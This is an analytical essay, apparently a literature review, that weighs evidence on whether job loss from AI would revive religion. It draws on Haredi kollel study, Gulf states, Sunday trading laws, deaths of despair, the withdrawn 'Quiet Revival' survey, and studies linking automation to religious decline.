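In a 2021 study of 8,113 older Americans, Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans used the ages at which people qualify for a public pension to separate the effect of retirement from the reasons some people retire early. Many people retire at these ages, but their health and character don't suddenly change then, so a jump in their sense of purpose is probably due to retirement. Purpose rose considerably, mainly among poorer people who had left jobs they disliked. This supports Koppel's guess that people whose jobs are drudgery would be happy to lose them, and it gives little reason to expect that they would need religion to replace work.

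However, retirement is an honourable status that people expect for decades. A retired nurse can also look back on a career, unlike a 25-year-old who has never had a job.

### Israel's full-time scholars

Ultra-Orthodox Jews, or Haredim, make up about 13% or 14% of Israel's population, depending on how researchers identify them. According to *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026), one principle of Haredi life is a "society of scholars", in which men put Torah study first. Single men study in a yeshiva, a religious academy, and married men in a kollel. *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) counted 111,604 kollel students in 2023, up 82% in ten years. The Haredi population grows more slowly, by about half in a decade. Among Haredim aged 25 to 66, 54% of men have jobs, compared with 81% of women,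 and in many households the wife is the only earner.

These families are not secure by income. A third of Haredi families are poor, compared with 14% of other Jewish families. But poverty harms them less than one might expect. Cahaner and Malach report that 25% of Haredi households have trouble affording enough good food, slightly below the national figure of 27%. Haredim can borrow from interest-free community loan funds and buy from cheap community shops, and 40% of them volunteer, compared with 23% of other Jews. They have a kind of security, but it depends on their neighbours, and they could lose it by leaving the community.

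### Why poor fathers study instead of working

The economist Eli Berman (2000), in *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice*, tried to explain why Israeli Haredi men studied full time until age 40 on average while their families lived in poverty. Conscription was part of the reason. The army deferred service only for full-time students, so a man who took even a part-time job could be called up. But a father of five became permanently exempt at 35, and other men at 41. Berman (1999), in *Subsidized Sacrifice*, found that 46% of Haredi men aged 41 to 45 were still studying even after they were exempt.

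At 35, a Haredi student in Israel could have earned more than twice his stipend by working, so he was not studying for the money. A love of learning doesn't fully explain the choice either, because Haredi men in other countries, often followers of the same rabbis, usually stopped studying in their mid-twenties. In Montreal's Hasidic community, only 6% of men aged 25 or older studied full time. The communities abroad were richer than those in Israel, so they could have afforded more study.

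Berman argues that a Haredi community works like a club whose members insure one another. They visit the sick, lend money, and help people find jobs and spouses. Such a club attracts people who want help without giving any, so it needs a way to keep them out. Years of study without a wage do this, because a man who mainly wants money is less willing to accept them than a committed one. Religious prohibitions also tie members to the group. If a man can eat only strictly kosher food, he has fewer ways to enjoy a high salary and more reason to spend his time helping his neighbours.

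In a simplified version of the model, *B* is what membership is worth to an uncommitted man, and *w* is what he loses by studying for a year. The community can keep him out by expecting *B/w* years of study. If *B* is $200,000 and *w* is $20,000, ten years are enough. If the government then offers members benefits worth another $100,000, the community has to expect 15 years. The extra five years would cost him the $100,000 that the government added. This is why Berman thinks that subsidies to such a group mostly lead it to demand greater sacrifices.

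His best evidence comes from a change in who received the subsidies. In 1984 Sephardi Haredim, whose families mostly came from Arab countries, formed a national party, Shas, which soon won much more funding for its schools and yeshivas. The share of Sephardi Haredi men aged 25 to 54 in full-time study rose from 38% in the early 1980s to 54% in the mid-1990s, while among Haredim of European origin it rose from 47% to 54%. The average number of children per Sephardi Haredi woman rose from 4.6 to 6.6, compared with an increase of 0.7 in the European group. Subsidies probably caused some of this, but Shas was also a religious movement, and its teaching may have contributed.

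Critics have questioned whether study works as a signal of commitment. The economist Yoram Weiss pointed out that neighbours who have known a man for 40 years should not need further proof. Berman replied that the students disagree. When asked whether they could still stray at 40 with six children, they say that they haven't been tested until they leave. A man of that age will also soon need the community's help to buy apartments for his children when they marry. Rosenberg (2001), in *Club Theory and The Ultra-Orthodox Jewish Community*, argued that some of Berman's assumptions do not fit how Haredim behave. *Untangling expectations and sacrifices*, a study of 256 Haredi men, found that men's sacrifices only partly matched the formal criteria for membership. Some free riders got in, and some devout men received no reward for their devotion. So the club model probably explains why communities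 expect so much study better than it explains which men study.

### What happened when the state cut its support

In June 2024 Israel's High Court ruled that the army must draft yeshiva students and that the state had no legal basis for subsidizing the study of men who should be serving (Library of Congress, *High Court Rules that State Must Draft Yeshiva Students to the Military*, 2024). State funding for Chevron Yeshiva in Jerusalem fell from nearly 9 million shekels in 2023 to 800,000 over most of 2025 (The Yeshiva World, *Drastic Cutbacks Exposed*, 2025). The Mir Yeshiva, which has many older students, lost only about half its funding.

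Students who have not settled their status with the army also lost a discount on their national insurance contributions, under the National Insurance Institute's *Implementation of the High Court decision* (2026). Other rules deny daycare subsidies to the families of men who avoid the draft, and a new petition challenged those rules in November 2026, according to Israel National News' *Daycare subsidy battle returns to Supreme Court* (2026).

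The community made up some of the loss. Rabbis raised about $120 million in the United States, according to Ynetnews' *Haredi leaders raise hundreds of millions in US for Israeli yeshivas*, but a year after the freeze most of the money was gone. Many towns still supported yeshivas with grants, tax exemptions and land, according to the petition described in The Yeshiva World's *Going After the Yeshivos’ Lifeline*.

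If money kept Haredi men in study, the cuts should have pushed them into jobs. Earlier evidence suggests that financial pressure can do this. Only about a third of Haredi men had jobs in 2002 and more than half did by 2015, a rise that Cahaner and Malach attribute to economic need and to government policies that encouraged work. But Regev and Miletzky find that male employment has slipped since 2023, especially among the young. One reason may be that taking a formal job could make a man easier to draft. According to Ynetnews' *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues*, the army's efforts to draft more Haredim were aimed partly at men with official payslips who were not enrolled in a yeshiva. The court's ruling changed both the money and the risk of conscription, so we can't tell from it what would happen if only the money changed.

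The cuts may not last. i24NEWS's *Eisenkot, UTJ make progress in coalition talks despite deadlock over conscription law* (2026) reports that the Haredi party United Torah Judaism has demanded exemptions from conscription without quotas or sanctions, and the return of lost benefits. The Jerusalem Post's *Yashar, UTJ near coalition agreement as Naftali Bennett abandoned by B'Yachad* reports that on 3 December 2026 the party's negotiators agreed on a conscription framework with Gadi Eisenkot, who was trying to form a government, but that the party's rabbis had yet to approve it.

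### Would full-time study survive the end of paid work?

The scholars studied Talmud because they grew up in a community that expected it, not because they had free time to fill. Donors, taxpayers and working wives made it possible. The comparison with richer Haredim abroad also suggests that more money does not by itself lead to more study. The kollel shows that religion can organize a life without a job, as Koppel hopes, but it does not show that people without jobs will want such a life.

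In Berman's model, study proves a man's commitment because he gives up wages to do it. If paid work ended, he would have no wages to give up, and ten years of study would show much less commitment than they do now. The community might then ask for even more study, or for some other sacrifice, such as following stricter rules about technology.

A guaranteed income would have the opposite effect, because people would need the community's help less. *B* would fall, and so would the number of free riders the community has to keep out. Young men who stay partly because they need loans and an apartment could afford to leave. The kollels might then lose their least committed students and become easier for devout outsiders to join.

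### Citizens of Gulf oil states

In Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, oil and gas revenue pays for much of what citizens need, and migrants do most of the private-sector work, somewhat as machines would in the AI scenario. Governments provide free health care and schooling, help with housing, and public-sector jobs for most citizens who work. In 2011, Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500 at the time) and free basic food for more than a year.

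These countries are still very religious. In Gallup surveys from 2009, more than nine in ten people in each country called religion an important part of their daily lives. The figure was 99% in Yemen, by far the poorest country on the Arabian peninsula, so wealth seems to have made little difference. Gallup's Gulf samples included Arab migrants as well as citizens, but nearly all the Qatari citizens interviewed for the World Values Survey in 2010 called religion very important.

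This counts against any simple claim that money weakens religion, but less clearly against the existential security thesis, which is about the conditions people grow up in. More than one in 20 Saudi babies born in 1980 died before their first birthday, so many of today's Saudi parents come from families that knew real danger. Kuwait is harder for the thesis to explain. It became rich in the 1950s, and its infant mortality had fallen to about 15 per 1,000 births by 1990, so at least one generation of adults grew up fairly safe.

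Norris and Inglehart could answer that Kuwaitis have other reasons to feel insecure. Iraq invaded their country in 1990, and their income depends on the price of oil and on decisions by a ruling family. That is plausible, but surveys would have to show that Kuwaitis worry more than, say, Danes.

The surveys may also overstate how religious people are. Leaving Islam is a crime in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and a Qatari with doubts might not mention them to an interviewer. A question about how important religion is also can't distinguish a man who prays five times a day from one who prays only on Fridays when nearly everyone gives the same answer, so a fall in daily prayer could go unnoticed for years.

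Gulf governments also do much to keep religion part of everyday life. They pay for mosques, teach Islam in schools and shorten the working day during Ramadan. Saudi Arabia long made shops close during prayers, a rule it relaxed in 2021. A child there can grow up secure in a society that does not treat religion as optional. The Gulf shows that religion can remain strong among people with a secure income, but most men there have jobs, so it offers little evidence about the effects of losing work.

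### What people without jobs do all day

The economists Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis studied how Americans used the time they no longer spent working during the recession that began in 2007. They compared time diaries from states where work fell a lot with those from states where it fell less. About 30% of the lost working hours went to housework and similar tasks, and another 50% went to leisure, mostly sleep and television. The rest went to activities such as child care, education and health care, so religion can have received only a small part. If someone who lost a 40-hour job followed this pattern, they would spend 12 more hours a week on housework and similar tasks and 20 more on leisure.

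Many of these people were looking for work and worried about money. The political economist Nicholas Eberstadt studied American men aged 25 to 54 who neither had a job nor were looking for one. They usually had some income, from a partner, relatives or disability benefits. They spent about five and a half hours a day watching television and films, and less time on religion and volunteering than men who had jobs. Many were ill, which may explain both why they were out of work and why they spent less time on religion. But their example is hard to reconcile with the prediction that people attend religious services more when they give up no wages by going.

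Older Americans also watch a lot of television, more than four hours a day on average. It is easy to watch an extra hour because television requires no planning, travel or company. AI can probably make home entertainment even more absorbing, so congregations might find it no easier to attract people who have gained free time by not working.

### When shops opened on Sundays

Gruber and Hungerman (2008), in *The Church Versus the Mall*, measured this kind of competition directly. By the end of the nineteenth century, nearly every American state had "blue laws", which restricted business and other activities on Sundays. States began repealing them in large numbers in the 1960s, at different times, so Gruber and Hungerman could compare changes in people's habits after a repeal with changes in states that had not changed their laws.

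Church attendance and donations fell after a repeal. People did not cut back in the same way on non-religious charities and clubs, and religion had not been weakening before the laws changed. In *Does Church Attendance Cause People to Vote?*, Gerber, Gruber and Hungerman (2015) later estimated the fall in attendance at 5%, which would reduce a congregation of 200 to about 190 on a typical Sunday.

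Most of those affected kept going to church, but less often. Hungerman explained in Christianity Today's *Blue Law Special* (2006) that weekly churchgoers might start going once a month, and monthly ones only at Christmas and Easter. Even so, Gruber and Hungerman found that drinking and drug use rose among people who had been religious, and that the gap in heavy drinking between them and non-religious people fell by about half. Drinking doesn't measure faith, but this suggests that a congregation influences people partly by occupying their time and surrounding them with others who behave in a certain way.

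Repealing a Sunday closing law gave people two new reasons to skip church: they could go shopping, or they could earn money working in a shop. The end of paid work would remove only the second reason. If most people who stopped attending were working, the end of jobs should bring some of them back. If most were shopping or enjoying themselves, it would not, and better entertainment would draw more people away. Researchers could learn which is more likely by checking whether attendance fell more among people who took Sunday jobs.

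### Who has a claim on the free time?

Blue laws, which restricted Sunday trade, kept the morning free for people who already went to church, but they did not make anyone believe in God. Prayer closures in Saudi Arabia similarly kept time free for people who already prayed. A kollel, where married Jewish men study religious texts full time, sets aside the whole week. A typical American church takes up little of its members' time outside Sunday morning, so it gives those who lose their jobs nowhere new to go on weekdays.

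Volunteering follows a similar pattern. A study that repeatedly interviewed older people in 19 European countries between 2011 and 2018 found that they volunteered more often after they retired. The increase was larger among religious people and in countries where volunteering was already common. Retirement gave nearly everyone more time, but people who already had ties to a group, or had many groups around them, were more likely to use it to volunteer. Religious practice may well work the same way, though the study did not test that.

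The end of paid work could therefore widen the religious differences between communities. In Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city near Tel Aviv, a man who lost his job could within days join a kollel, an institute where married men study religious texts full time, and his neighbours would approve. In Stockholm, few people would expect a man who lost his job to go anywhere in particular. A Swedish parish that wanted him to take part would probably have to offer daily meals, classes or useful tasks before he got used to staying at home.

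## Does a lack of meaning lead people to religion?

Free time alone would not cause a religious revival, because people would also have to want something that religion offers. Writers like Siegman assume that people who lose the meaning work gave them will look for it in religion. People in religious countries report more meaning in their lives, but this could be because religion gives people meaning. It doesn't show that people who lack meaning turn to religion. During disasters, the people who pray more are mostly those who grew up praying. The Americans who suffered most from the loss of industrial jobs were leaving their churches.

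### Meaning in rich and poor countries

*Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (Oishi and Diener, 2014) compared 132 countries using the Gallup World Poll. People in rich countries were much more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to say that their lives had meaning. Poor countries were also more religious, which accounted for part of the difference in meaning, even after controlling for education, birth rates and individualism.

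The Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life* compares different countries but doesn't follow any of them as they grow richer. Its evidence therefore doesn't establish its claim that people lose a sense of meaning as their countries become richer and religion becomes less central to their lives.

Even if religion gives people meaning, the revival argument holds only if a lack of meaning makes people religious. If it did, rich countries, where more people lack meaning, should be returning to religion. Zhirkov and Inglehart found instead that religion declined faster in countries that were already secure. Perhaps many people there have no clear sense of purpose but are satisfied enough with their lives not to look for one. If AI made everyone comfortable, many people who lost their jobs might react the same way.

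### Earthquakes, terrorism and the pandemic

Researchers can rarely tell when someone's life stopped making sense to them, so it is easier to study how religion changes after an event with a known date, such as an earthquake. The New Zealand earthquake of 2011 is one of the clearest cases of a disaster that made people more religious. Sibley and Bulbulia concluded that even some secular people had turned to religion.

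Surprise seems to matter. Molteni describes research by the economist Jeanet Bentzen, who found that unexpected earthquakes, tsunamis and volcanic eruptions made people more religious, especially in regions that rarely had them. Foreseeable disasters in places where they were common had no such effect. If the same is true of losing work, people who had spent ten years expecting AI to replace them might turn to religion less than people who lost their jobs without warning.

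After the unexpected terrorist attacks of September 2001, the sociologist Jeremy Uecker found only modest and short-lived changes in the religiosity of young American adults, and no general revival.

The COVID-19 pandemic had a similar effect in several countries. Bentzen found that Google searches for prayer rose by about 30% worldwide. In another study, a third of American believers said the outbreak had strengthened their faith. Religiosity also rose in Germany, where the increase was related to people's worries about themselves but not about society. But during Germany's second wave and second lockdown, people prayed and meditated less and had less trust in a higher power. Researchers in the Netherlands found that religiosity hardly changed and was more stable than any other opinion or value they examined.

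All these events threatened people's safety, so they are only indirect evidence about meaning. A woman whose father is on a ventilator is frightened and may pray for him to live, but a man who has lost his job and has a guaranteed income isn't in danger and has nothing so urgent to pray for. A disaster can even give people a purpose, such as digging their neighbours out of the rubble.

The death of a partner is a closer comparison, because people can build their lives around a partner. In Molteni's own analysis, it raised the probability of attending services at least monthly by about four percentage points. If losing a husband or wife has such a small effect, losing a career would probably not have a much larger one.

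### People who were searching for meaning

*Turning toward or away from God* (Leonhardt, Fahmi and colleagues, 2023), a study of the pandemic, asked 685 religious Americans about meaning at the end of May 2020. People who had become more devout and people who had become less devout were both more likely to be searching for meaning than people whose devotion had not changed. Only those who had become more devout were also more likely to feel that their lives had meaning.

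Participants explained the changes in their own words. Those who had become more devout mentioned the uncertainty of life, needing a higher power and worshipping on their own. Those who had become less devout said they couldn't worship with others, that religion wasn't a priority, or that events had made it hard to believe in God. The same crisis could therefore make people either more or less devout.

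The survey can't show whether the search for meaning came first, because Leonhardt and colleagues interviewed people only once and relied on them to say how they had changed. A woman might have started searching for meaning because she had lost her faith. But the findings do show that looking for meaning need not lead people towards religion, contrary to what the revival argument assumes.

Leonhardt and colleagues also recruited 336 atheists, agnostics and people with no religious affiliation, but left them out of the main analysis because some of the questions didn't apply to them. Over months that were frightening for many of them, about 90% reported no change in devotion, while about 6% (roughly 20 people) became more devout and about 3% (roughly 10) became less devout.

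### Why upbringing matters

People who turn to religion in a crisis have mostly had a religious upbringing, as had the Italians who prayed more when a relative caught COVID-19. People without a religious upbringing would first have to become convinced that God exists, at a time when they have other worries.

Distress may also stop people from leaving a religion. Lang, Palíšek and Chvaja (2026), in *The longitudinal associations of material security and belief in God*, cite research in which emotionally unstable teenagers were more likely than others to stay religious as they grew up. Those teenagers already had a faith, and most of the evidence suggests that a religious upbringing makes a large difference to whether distress leads people to religion. It is probably not an absolute requirement, though, given Sibley and Bulbulia's finding about secular New Zealanders.

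If so, the size of a revival would depend on how many people had a religious upbringing. Suppose that losing the meaning they found in work makes 20% of people with a religious upbringing more religious, but only 2% of other people. In a country where 80% of people had a religious upbringing, about 16% of those who lost their work would become more religious. In a country where only 20% had one, about 6% would. Since younger generations in most rich countries were raised less religiously than older ones, a revival would be smaller if paid work ended in 2060 than if it ended in 2035.

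### An experiment with secular people

The psychologist of religion Martin Lang and his colleague Radim Chvaja tested whether insecurity could lead secular people to join a religious group. They recruited 811 people in the United States and Poland to play an economic game (Fillon, 2024, *Understanding links between secularization, rationalisation and insecurity*).

Lang and Chvaja adapted a game in which two players each claim part of a sum of money. If the claims add up to no more than the total, both players get what they claimed. Otherwise, neither gets anything. With $10 to share, for example, claims of $7 and $5 would leave both players with nothing. The researchers made cooperation riskier for some players than for others. Players could then join a group that had rules about cooperating, at some cost to themselves, or a group without rules. The researchers presented the group with rules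 as religious to some players and as secular to others.

When the group with rules was secular, players who faced more risk were more likely to choose it. When it was religious, the result was inconclusive, partly because more people than expected joined it even when they were safe. Most players did not choose the religious group. The effect of insecurity became clear only when Lang and Chvaja also reversed each player's situation and combined the results. Their laboratory, LEVYNA, reports that insecurity had a weak effect on what people did but a much stronger effect than expected on how willing they said they were to join.

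The players risked losing money to a greedy partner, which is very different from losing a sense of purpose. But the secular group attracted people who wanted reliable partners without asking them to accept any religion. People who lose their jobs might likewise be satisfied with a sports club or a choir. And if people outside the laboratory also express interest in joining more often than they join, few of those who tell churches they are interested could end up attending.

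### American communities that lost factories and churchgoers

Siegman based his prediction of a revival partly on industrial towns like Lancaster, Ohio. Lancaster's main employer, the glassmaker Anchor Hocking, made drastic cutbacks. In a book about the city cited by The Christian Century, Brian Alexander writes that some residents retreated into the certainty of fundamentalist Christianity while others drifted away from religion altogether.

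Nationally, more people seem to have moved away from religion. In *Deaths of Despair and the Decline of American Religion*, Giles, Hungerman and Oostrom (2023) studied deaths from suicide, drug poisoning and alcoholic liver disease, which Case and Deaton called "deaths of despair". Among white Americans aged 45 to 64, these deaths fell during the 1980s and began to rise in the early 1990s. By 1996 the rate was 38.5 per 100,000, rather than the 33 it would have been if the earlier trend had continued.

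Middle-aged white people without a college degree, the group that accounted for most of the rise, had already begun to leave their churches. In the 1970s they were slightly more likely than other Americans to attend every week. By the end of the 1990s their weekly attendance had fallen by 32% from its peak, and they were no more likely to attend than other Americans.

| Period | Change in the United States |
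|---|---|
| From 1979 | Manufacturing employment falls from its peak |
| Late 1980s | Church attendance begins to fall sharply |
| Early 1990s | Deaths of despair begin to rise |
| 1996 | The opioid painkiller OxyContin goes on sale |
| Early 2000s | Competition from Chinese imports destroys many factory jobs |

The decline in churchgoing therefore came before the rise in deaths and before the surge of Chinese imports that Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (2025) describes. But it did not come before all the job losses, since many steel and car towns had lost their factories by the early 1980s. The national figures can't show which came first in a particular town. Still, this group was going to church much less, when it should have been going more if losing purpose made people religious.

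Giles and colleagues don't think changes in income contributed much to the decline. Like Inglehart, they mainly blame the link between religion and conservative politics, which grew much stronger in the 1980s.

### Whether losing religion caused despair

Leaving church may have made people's lives worse. Giles and colleagues tested this by studying the repeal of state laws against Sunday trading, as Gruber and Hungerman had done. They estimate that repeal reduced weekly attendance among middle-aged people by five to ten percentage points and caused about two extra deaths of despair a year per 100,000 people in that age group.

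Weekly attendance among middle-aged white people without a degree fell by about ten percentage points between 1986 and 1992, and by 1995 deaths were about five per 100,000 above the earlier trend. If a ten-point fall in attendance causes two extra deaths per 100,000, it would explain two-fifths of that rise. This calculation is rough because the estimated effect of repeal on weekly attendance in this age group was not statistically significant. Suicides clearly rose, but the results for drug poisonings were much less certain.

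People who stopped attending services may have missed the company more than the faith. The share of Americans who prayed every day hardly changed while attendance was falling. The Economist's *Power of the pew* reports on research that associated attending services, but not private prayer, with fewer deaths of despair. Charles Fain Lehman argues in the Institute for Family Studies' *Did the Decline in Religiosity Cause Deaths of Despair?* that any close personal ties might protect people as well as a church does. He also notes that opioids explain far more of the later deaths.

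In *Churches and Local Economies*, Kashner and Pienkny (2025) studied the Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, whose local churches often closed when the pastor died. After such a death, the share of people in the local labour force fell by 0.3 percentage points and unemployment rose by the same amount, perhaps because people had heard about jobs through the congregation. Opioid deaths did not increase after pastors died, but they rose by 1.2 per 100,000 in counties where a court had convicted a pastor of sexual abuse. Losing trust in what a church stands for may therefore do more harm than losing the company of its congregation.

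This also means some places may have lost jobs because they lost churches, as well as the other way round. If a town has low church attendance and high unemployment, we can't tell from that alone which caused the other.

The best evidence for Siegman's view comes from a conference paper by Cesur and Yıldırım (2018), *Examining the link between the bitterness of lost jobs and clinging to religion*. They compared American communities between 1990 and 2010 and found that competition from Chinese imports reduced the number of churches but increased the number of religious adherents. The remaining churches may have grown as others closed. However, people can be adherents without attending often. Workers who lost their jobs also lost income, so they may have joined for help with the bills, as many Indonesians did during the Asian financial crisis. A guaranteed income would remove that reason.

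### Claims of a revival among young adults

If a lack of meaning is already leading people to religion, the change might appear first among young adults, who are struggling most to find work in the occupations exposed to AI. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, a report that seemed to show a large return to church. It used surveys by the polling company YouGov to estimate that 12% of adults in England and Wales went to church at least once a month in 2024, up from 8% in 2018. Among people aged 18 to 24, the figure had supposedly risen from 4% to 16%.

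The Bible Society withdrew the report in March 2026, according to The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report* (2026). Premier Christian News reported that YouGov had not switched on some of the quality controls meant to remove people who lived abroad, took the survey repeatedly or rushed through it. YouGov apologized and said that the Bible Society had reported the data accurately.

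A few careless or dishonest answers can make something rare look much more common than it is. Suppose 4% of young people really go to church every month, but one in ten survey responses is bogus and half of the bogus ones say "monthly". The survey would then put the figure at nearly 9%. The risk is greater in opt-in surveys, which recruit volunteers, often for a small payment. Pew Research Center had criticized the report for relying on such a survey before YouGov admitted the error, according to Christian Today's *Bible Society withdraws 'Quiet Revival' report as it admits data was 'faulty'*.

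The British Social Attitudes survey chooses addresses at random, so people can't volunteer for it. NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026) reports that 5% of British adults attended a Christian service every week in 2025, down from 8% in 2018. Among people under 35, it was 4%, and had stayed between 3% and 5% since 2017. The pandemic seems to have caused a lasting fall in churchgoing in Britain, even though it led people around the world to search for prayers.

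The Bible Society has since argued that young people who call themselves Christian practise their religion more than older Christians do. In a 2024 Pew survey, 50% of Christians aged 18 to 34 attended church at least monthly, compared with 34% of those aged 55 and over. NatCen found a much smaller gap, which averaged seven points before the pandemic and six points since, so it can't be evidence of a recent revival. Only a quarter of people under 35 now call themselves Christian, and those who still do may be unusually committed.

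Congregations can look younger without attracting anyone new, because weekly attendance among people aged 70 and over has halved since 2017, from 18% to 9%. If a church has 20 old members and 10 young ones and half the old ones stop coming, the young go from a third of the congregation to half. Some churches may also have gained young people. The Baptist Union's *Quiet Revival report* quotes Matt Ceaser, who works with young adults and increasingly hears of them turning up in churches.

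The evidence for a revival among young Americans is also weak. Pew's random-sample surveys up to 2025 show that the long decline in American religion has roughly levelled off since about 2020, but they show no clear sign of a revival among young adults. Gallup's surveys of all adults still show religion becoming less important over the decade to 2025. A pause in the decline would matter if it lasted, but it began before AI had affected many people's careers.

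None of these surveys asked whether people had lost work to AI. In 2025 the British survey included 976 people under 35, about 39 of whom attended a Christian service every week. A sample of that size would easily have shown a quadrupling of churchgoing among the young, but not a return to church among the much smaller number whose first jobs AI had taken.

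## Does contact with AI weaken religious belief?

Using AI or living around it could also change religion, even if no one loses a job. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) argues that robots and AI make people less religious. Its five studies show that automation and weaker religion tend to occur together, but they offer much less evidence that contact with AI makes believers lose their faith. By 2026 many religious people were asking chatbots for moral and spiritual advice, apparently more often than non-religious people were.

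### Religion's practical uses

People use religion partly to solve practical problems. In many folk religions, shamans perform rituals to predict the weather or choose a cure, and Christians pray more when they are ill or short of money. Jackson and colleagues argue that people who have machines to forecast, diagnose and plan for them have less need to ask God for help. As they pray and attend services less, their own belief weakens, and others see fewer signs that anyone takes religion seriously. Stolz and colleagues describe a similar process in families, where children come to doubt a faith that their parents seldom practise.

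Earlier technology solved practical problems too, and religion survived the industrial revolution. Jackson and colleagues think AI is different because people credit it with almost supernatural powers. They tested this at a seven-hour seminar on AI for business executives in Singapore, questioning some executives before the seminar and others after it. Those questioned afterwards agreed more strongly that AI lets humans "break" the laws of nature. On average, the two groups gave God, prayer and religious services about the same importance at work, but among very religious executives, those questioned afterwards rated prayer and services lower.

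Norris and Inglehart's existential security thesis holds that people need religion less when their lives become safer. Jackson and colleagues argue that people also need it less when they believe technology can solve their problems, even if their lives are no safer. Suppose a poor farmer in Nigeria starts asking a chatbot on his phone about the weather and his son's fever. Norris and Inglehart would expect him to pray about as much as before, because his life is still precarious, while Jackson's theory implies that he would pray less.

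The theory covers only part of religion, because people also turn to religion for purpose and moral guidance. When Jackson and colleagues asked religious people which problems made religion important to them, two of the strongest answers were making sense of the world and telling right from wrong. A separate group thought people seldom used AI for either. That group might answer differently now that many people ask chatbots about both.

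### Countries and cities with many robots

In the first study, Jackson and colleagues compared 68 countries from 2006 to 2019. They combined the number of industrial robots in each country with Gallup surveys in which about two million people said whether religion was an important part of their daily lives. Religiosity fell by about 3% per decade in countries with many robots and hardly changed in countries with few. The difference remained after they accounted for income per head, population, mobile phones and access to electricity, though the full analysis covered at most 49 countries.

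Countries that were more accepting of abortion, divorce and homosexuality were much less religious than others, but they did not become less religious any faster. This fits poorly with Inglehart's argument about fertility norms.

The robots themselves probably did not cause the decline. The results were similar whether Jackson and colleagues counted robots in factories, on farms, on building sites or in mines. Very few people see a mining robot, so the counts probably reflect something broader about advanced industrial economies. The data also contain some odd figures. Canada's average corresponds to about 350 robots and Austria's to about 7,000, possibly because early statistics counted Canadian robots together with American ones.

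The internet is another possible explanation. Dolan (2026), in *New study links the spread of the internet to a global decline*, describes research in 81 countries over three decades, in which religious affiliation tended to fall as internet access spread. Jackson's team accounted for mobile phone subscriptions but not for internet use. Countries with many robots usually also have fast, cheap internet, and far more people spend time online than work beside a robot.

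The second study compared 110 American metropolitan areas, which avoided some of the differences between countries. Between 2010 and 2015 the number of industrial robots grew by less than 2% in Shreveport, Louisiana, and by more than 33% in Charleston, West Virginia. The share of people who called religion important fell by about 3% per decade between 2008 and 2016 in areas where robot numbers grew quickly, but showed no clear change where they grew slowly. Income, population and how often people moved house did not explain the decline.

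However, a percentage growth rate is a poor measure of how many robots people encounter. A city that goes from 100 robots to 130 has a much higher growth rate than one that goes from 10,000 to 11,000, even though the second city adds far more robots.

Jackson and colleagues also used monthly Google searches to see which change came first. When Americans searched more for terms such as "AI" and "coding", they searched less for "prayer" ten months later. But of the twelve delays they tested, only this one showed a clear link, and more searches for prayer also predicted fewer searches about AI seven months later. With so many delays tested, either result could be a coincidence.

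### New Zealanders whose jobs involved programming

The third study is the most informative, because it followed the same people over time. It used the New Zealand panel that Sibley and Bulbulia had used to study the effects of the 2011 earthquake. Between 2009 and 2020, 69,021 people took part at least once, and most answered questions about religion more than once. Jackson and colleagues matched each person's job to an American database that rates how important different skills are in each occupation. They used the rating for programming as a proxy for contact with AI.

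People whose jobs involved one standard deviation more programming than average (standard deviation is a common measure of how widely people differ) had 0.55 times the odds of believing in God. Chicago Booth's *Where AI Thrives, Religion May Struggle* and the original paper both describe them as 45% less likely to believe, but 45% is the drop in odds, and the drop in probability is smaller. If half of the people whose jobs involve an average amount of programming believe, their odds are 1 to 1. Odds of 0.55 to 1 mean that about 35% believe, which is roughly 30% fewer.

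That comparison can't show whether the jobs changed anyone's beliefs, since people who don't believe in God may be more likely to become programmers. When Jackson and colleagues asked 402 religious people to imagine taking a new job, those who imagined working in AI expected religion to matter less in their lives than those who imagined working in medicine did. Some devout people may therefore avoid jobs in AI, and the researchers accept that this could explain part of the difference.

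To separate the two explanations, they compared 5,542 people who had answered at least six times with their earlier selves. When someone's job came to involve more programming, their odds of believing in God were 0.98 times what they had been. For a person with an even chance of believing, that is a fall from 50% to about 49.5%. The difference between people was also much smaller in this analysis, with an odds ratio of 0.93 rather than 0.55, so comparing 0.55 with 0.98 exaggerates how much of the original gap came from people's choice of job. Even the small change within people may not be due to programming, because someone who moves into programming may also move to a city or make more secular friends.

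Past jobs predicted belief better than current ones. Once Jackson and colleagues included the jobs people had reported in the two previous rounds, the current job no longer made a clear difference. The work may change people slowly, or people who stay in programming for years may differ from others to begin with.

The study also provides little evidence about AI as people know it today. A web developer in 2012 programmed all day but probably had little to do with AI, and the last interviews took place before ChatGPT existed. Programming jobs can't explain much of New Zealand's religious decline either. Between the second and the last round, the share of participants who believed in God fell from 61% to 41%, partly because the participants changed. Over the same years, the average importance of programming in their jobs rose only from about 13 to 15 on a 100-point scale.

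### An Indonesian factory and an online experiment

In the fourth study, 238 employees of an Indonesian food manufacturer, most of them Muslim, reported how often they had used AI that week and how religious they were in general. A week later they said how important God, prayer and their religious community had been to them in the past week, and how often they had prayed, read scripture or attended services. Those who used AI more were somewhat less religious, with a correlation of −0.24.

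Jackson and colleagues concluded that AI predicts a decline in religion because the link persisted after they adjusted for employees' general religiousness. But that measure barely predicted the employees' answers a week later, so adjusting for it can't remove much of the existing difference between devout and less devout employees. The team also argues that less religious people did not simply choose the AI work, because the company assigned it. But two of the three questions about AI were about how often employees started interactions with it themselves or used it informally, which they could choose to do.

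The fifth study was an experiment with about 1,400 people. Half read short texts about AI: ChatGPT, artificial X-ray images and farm equipment that adjusts itself. The others read about scientific discoveries, such as how plants breathe through pores in their leaves. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the reading strengthened their religious conviction and made them feel closer to God. Those who read about AI scored 0.4 points lower, or 0.7 points lower after adjustment for how impressive and technologically sophisticated the texts seemed. Nearly all of the difference came from religious participants.

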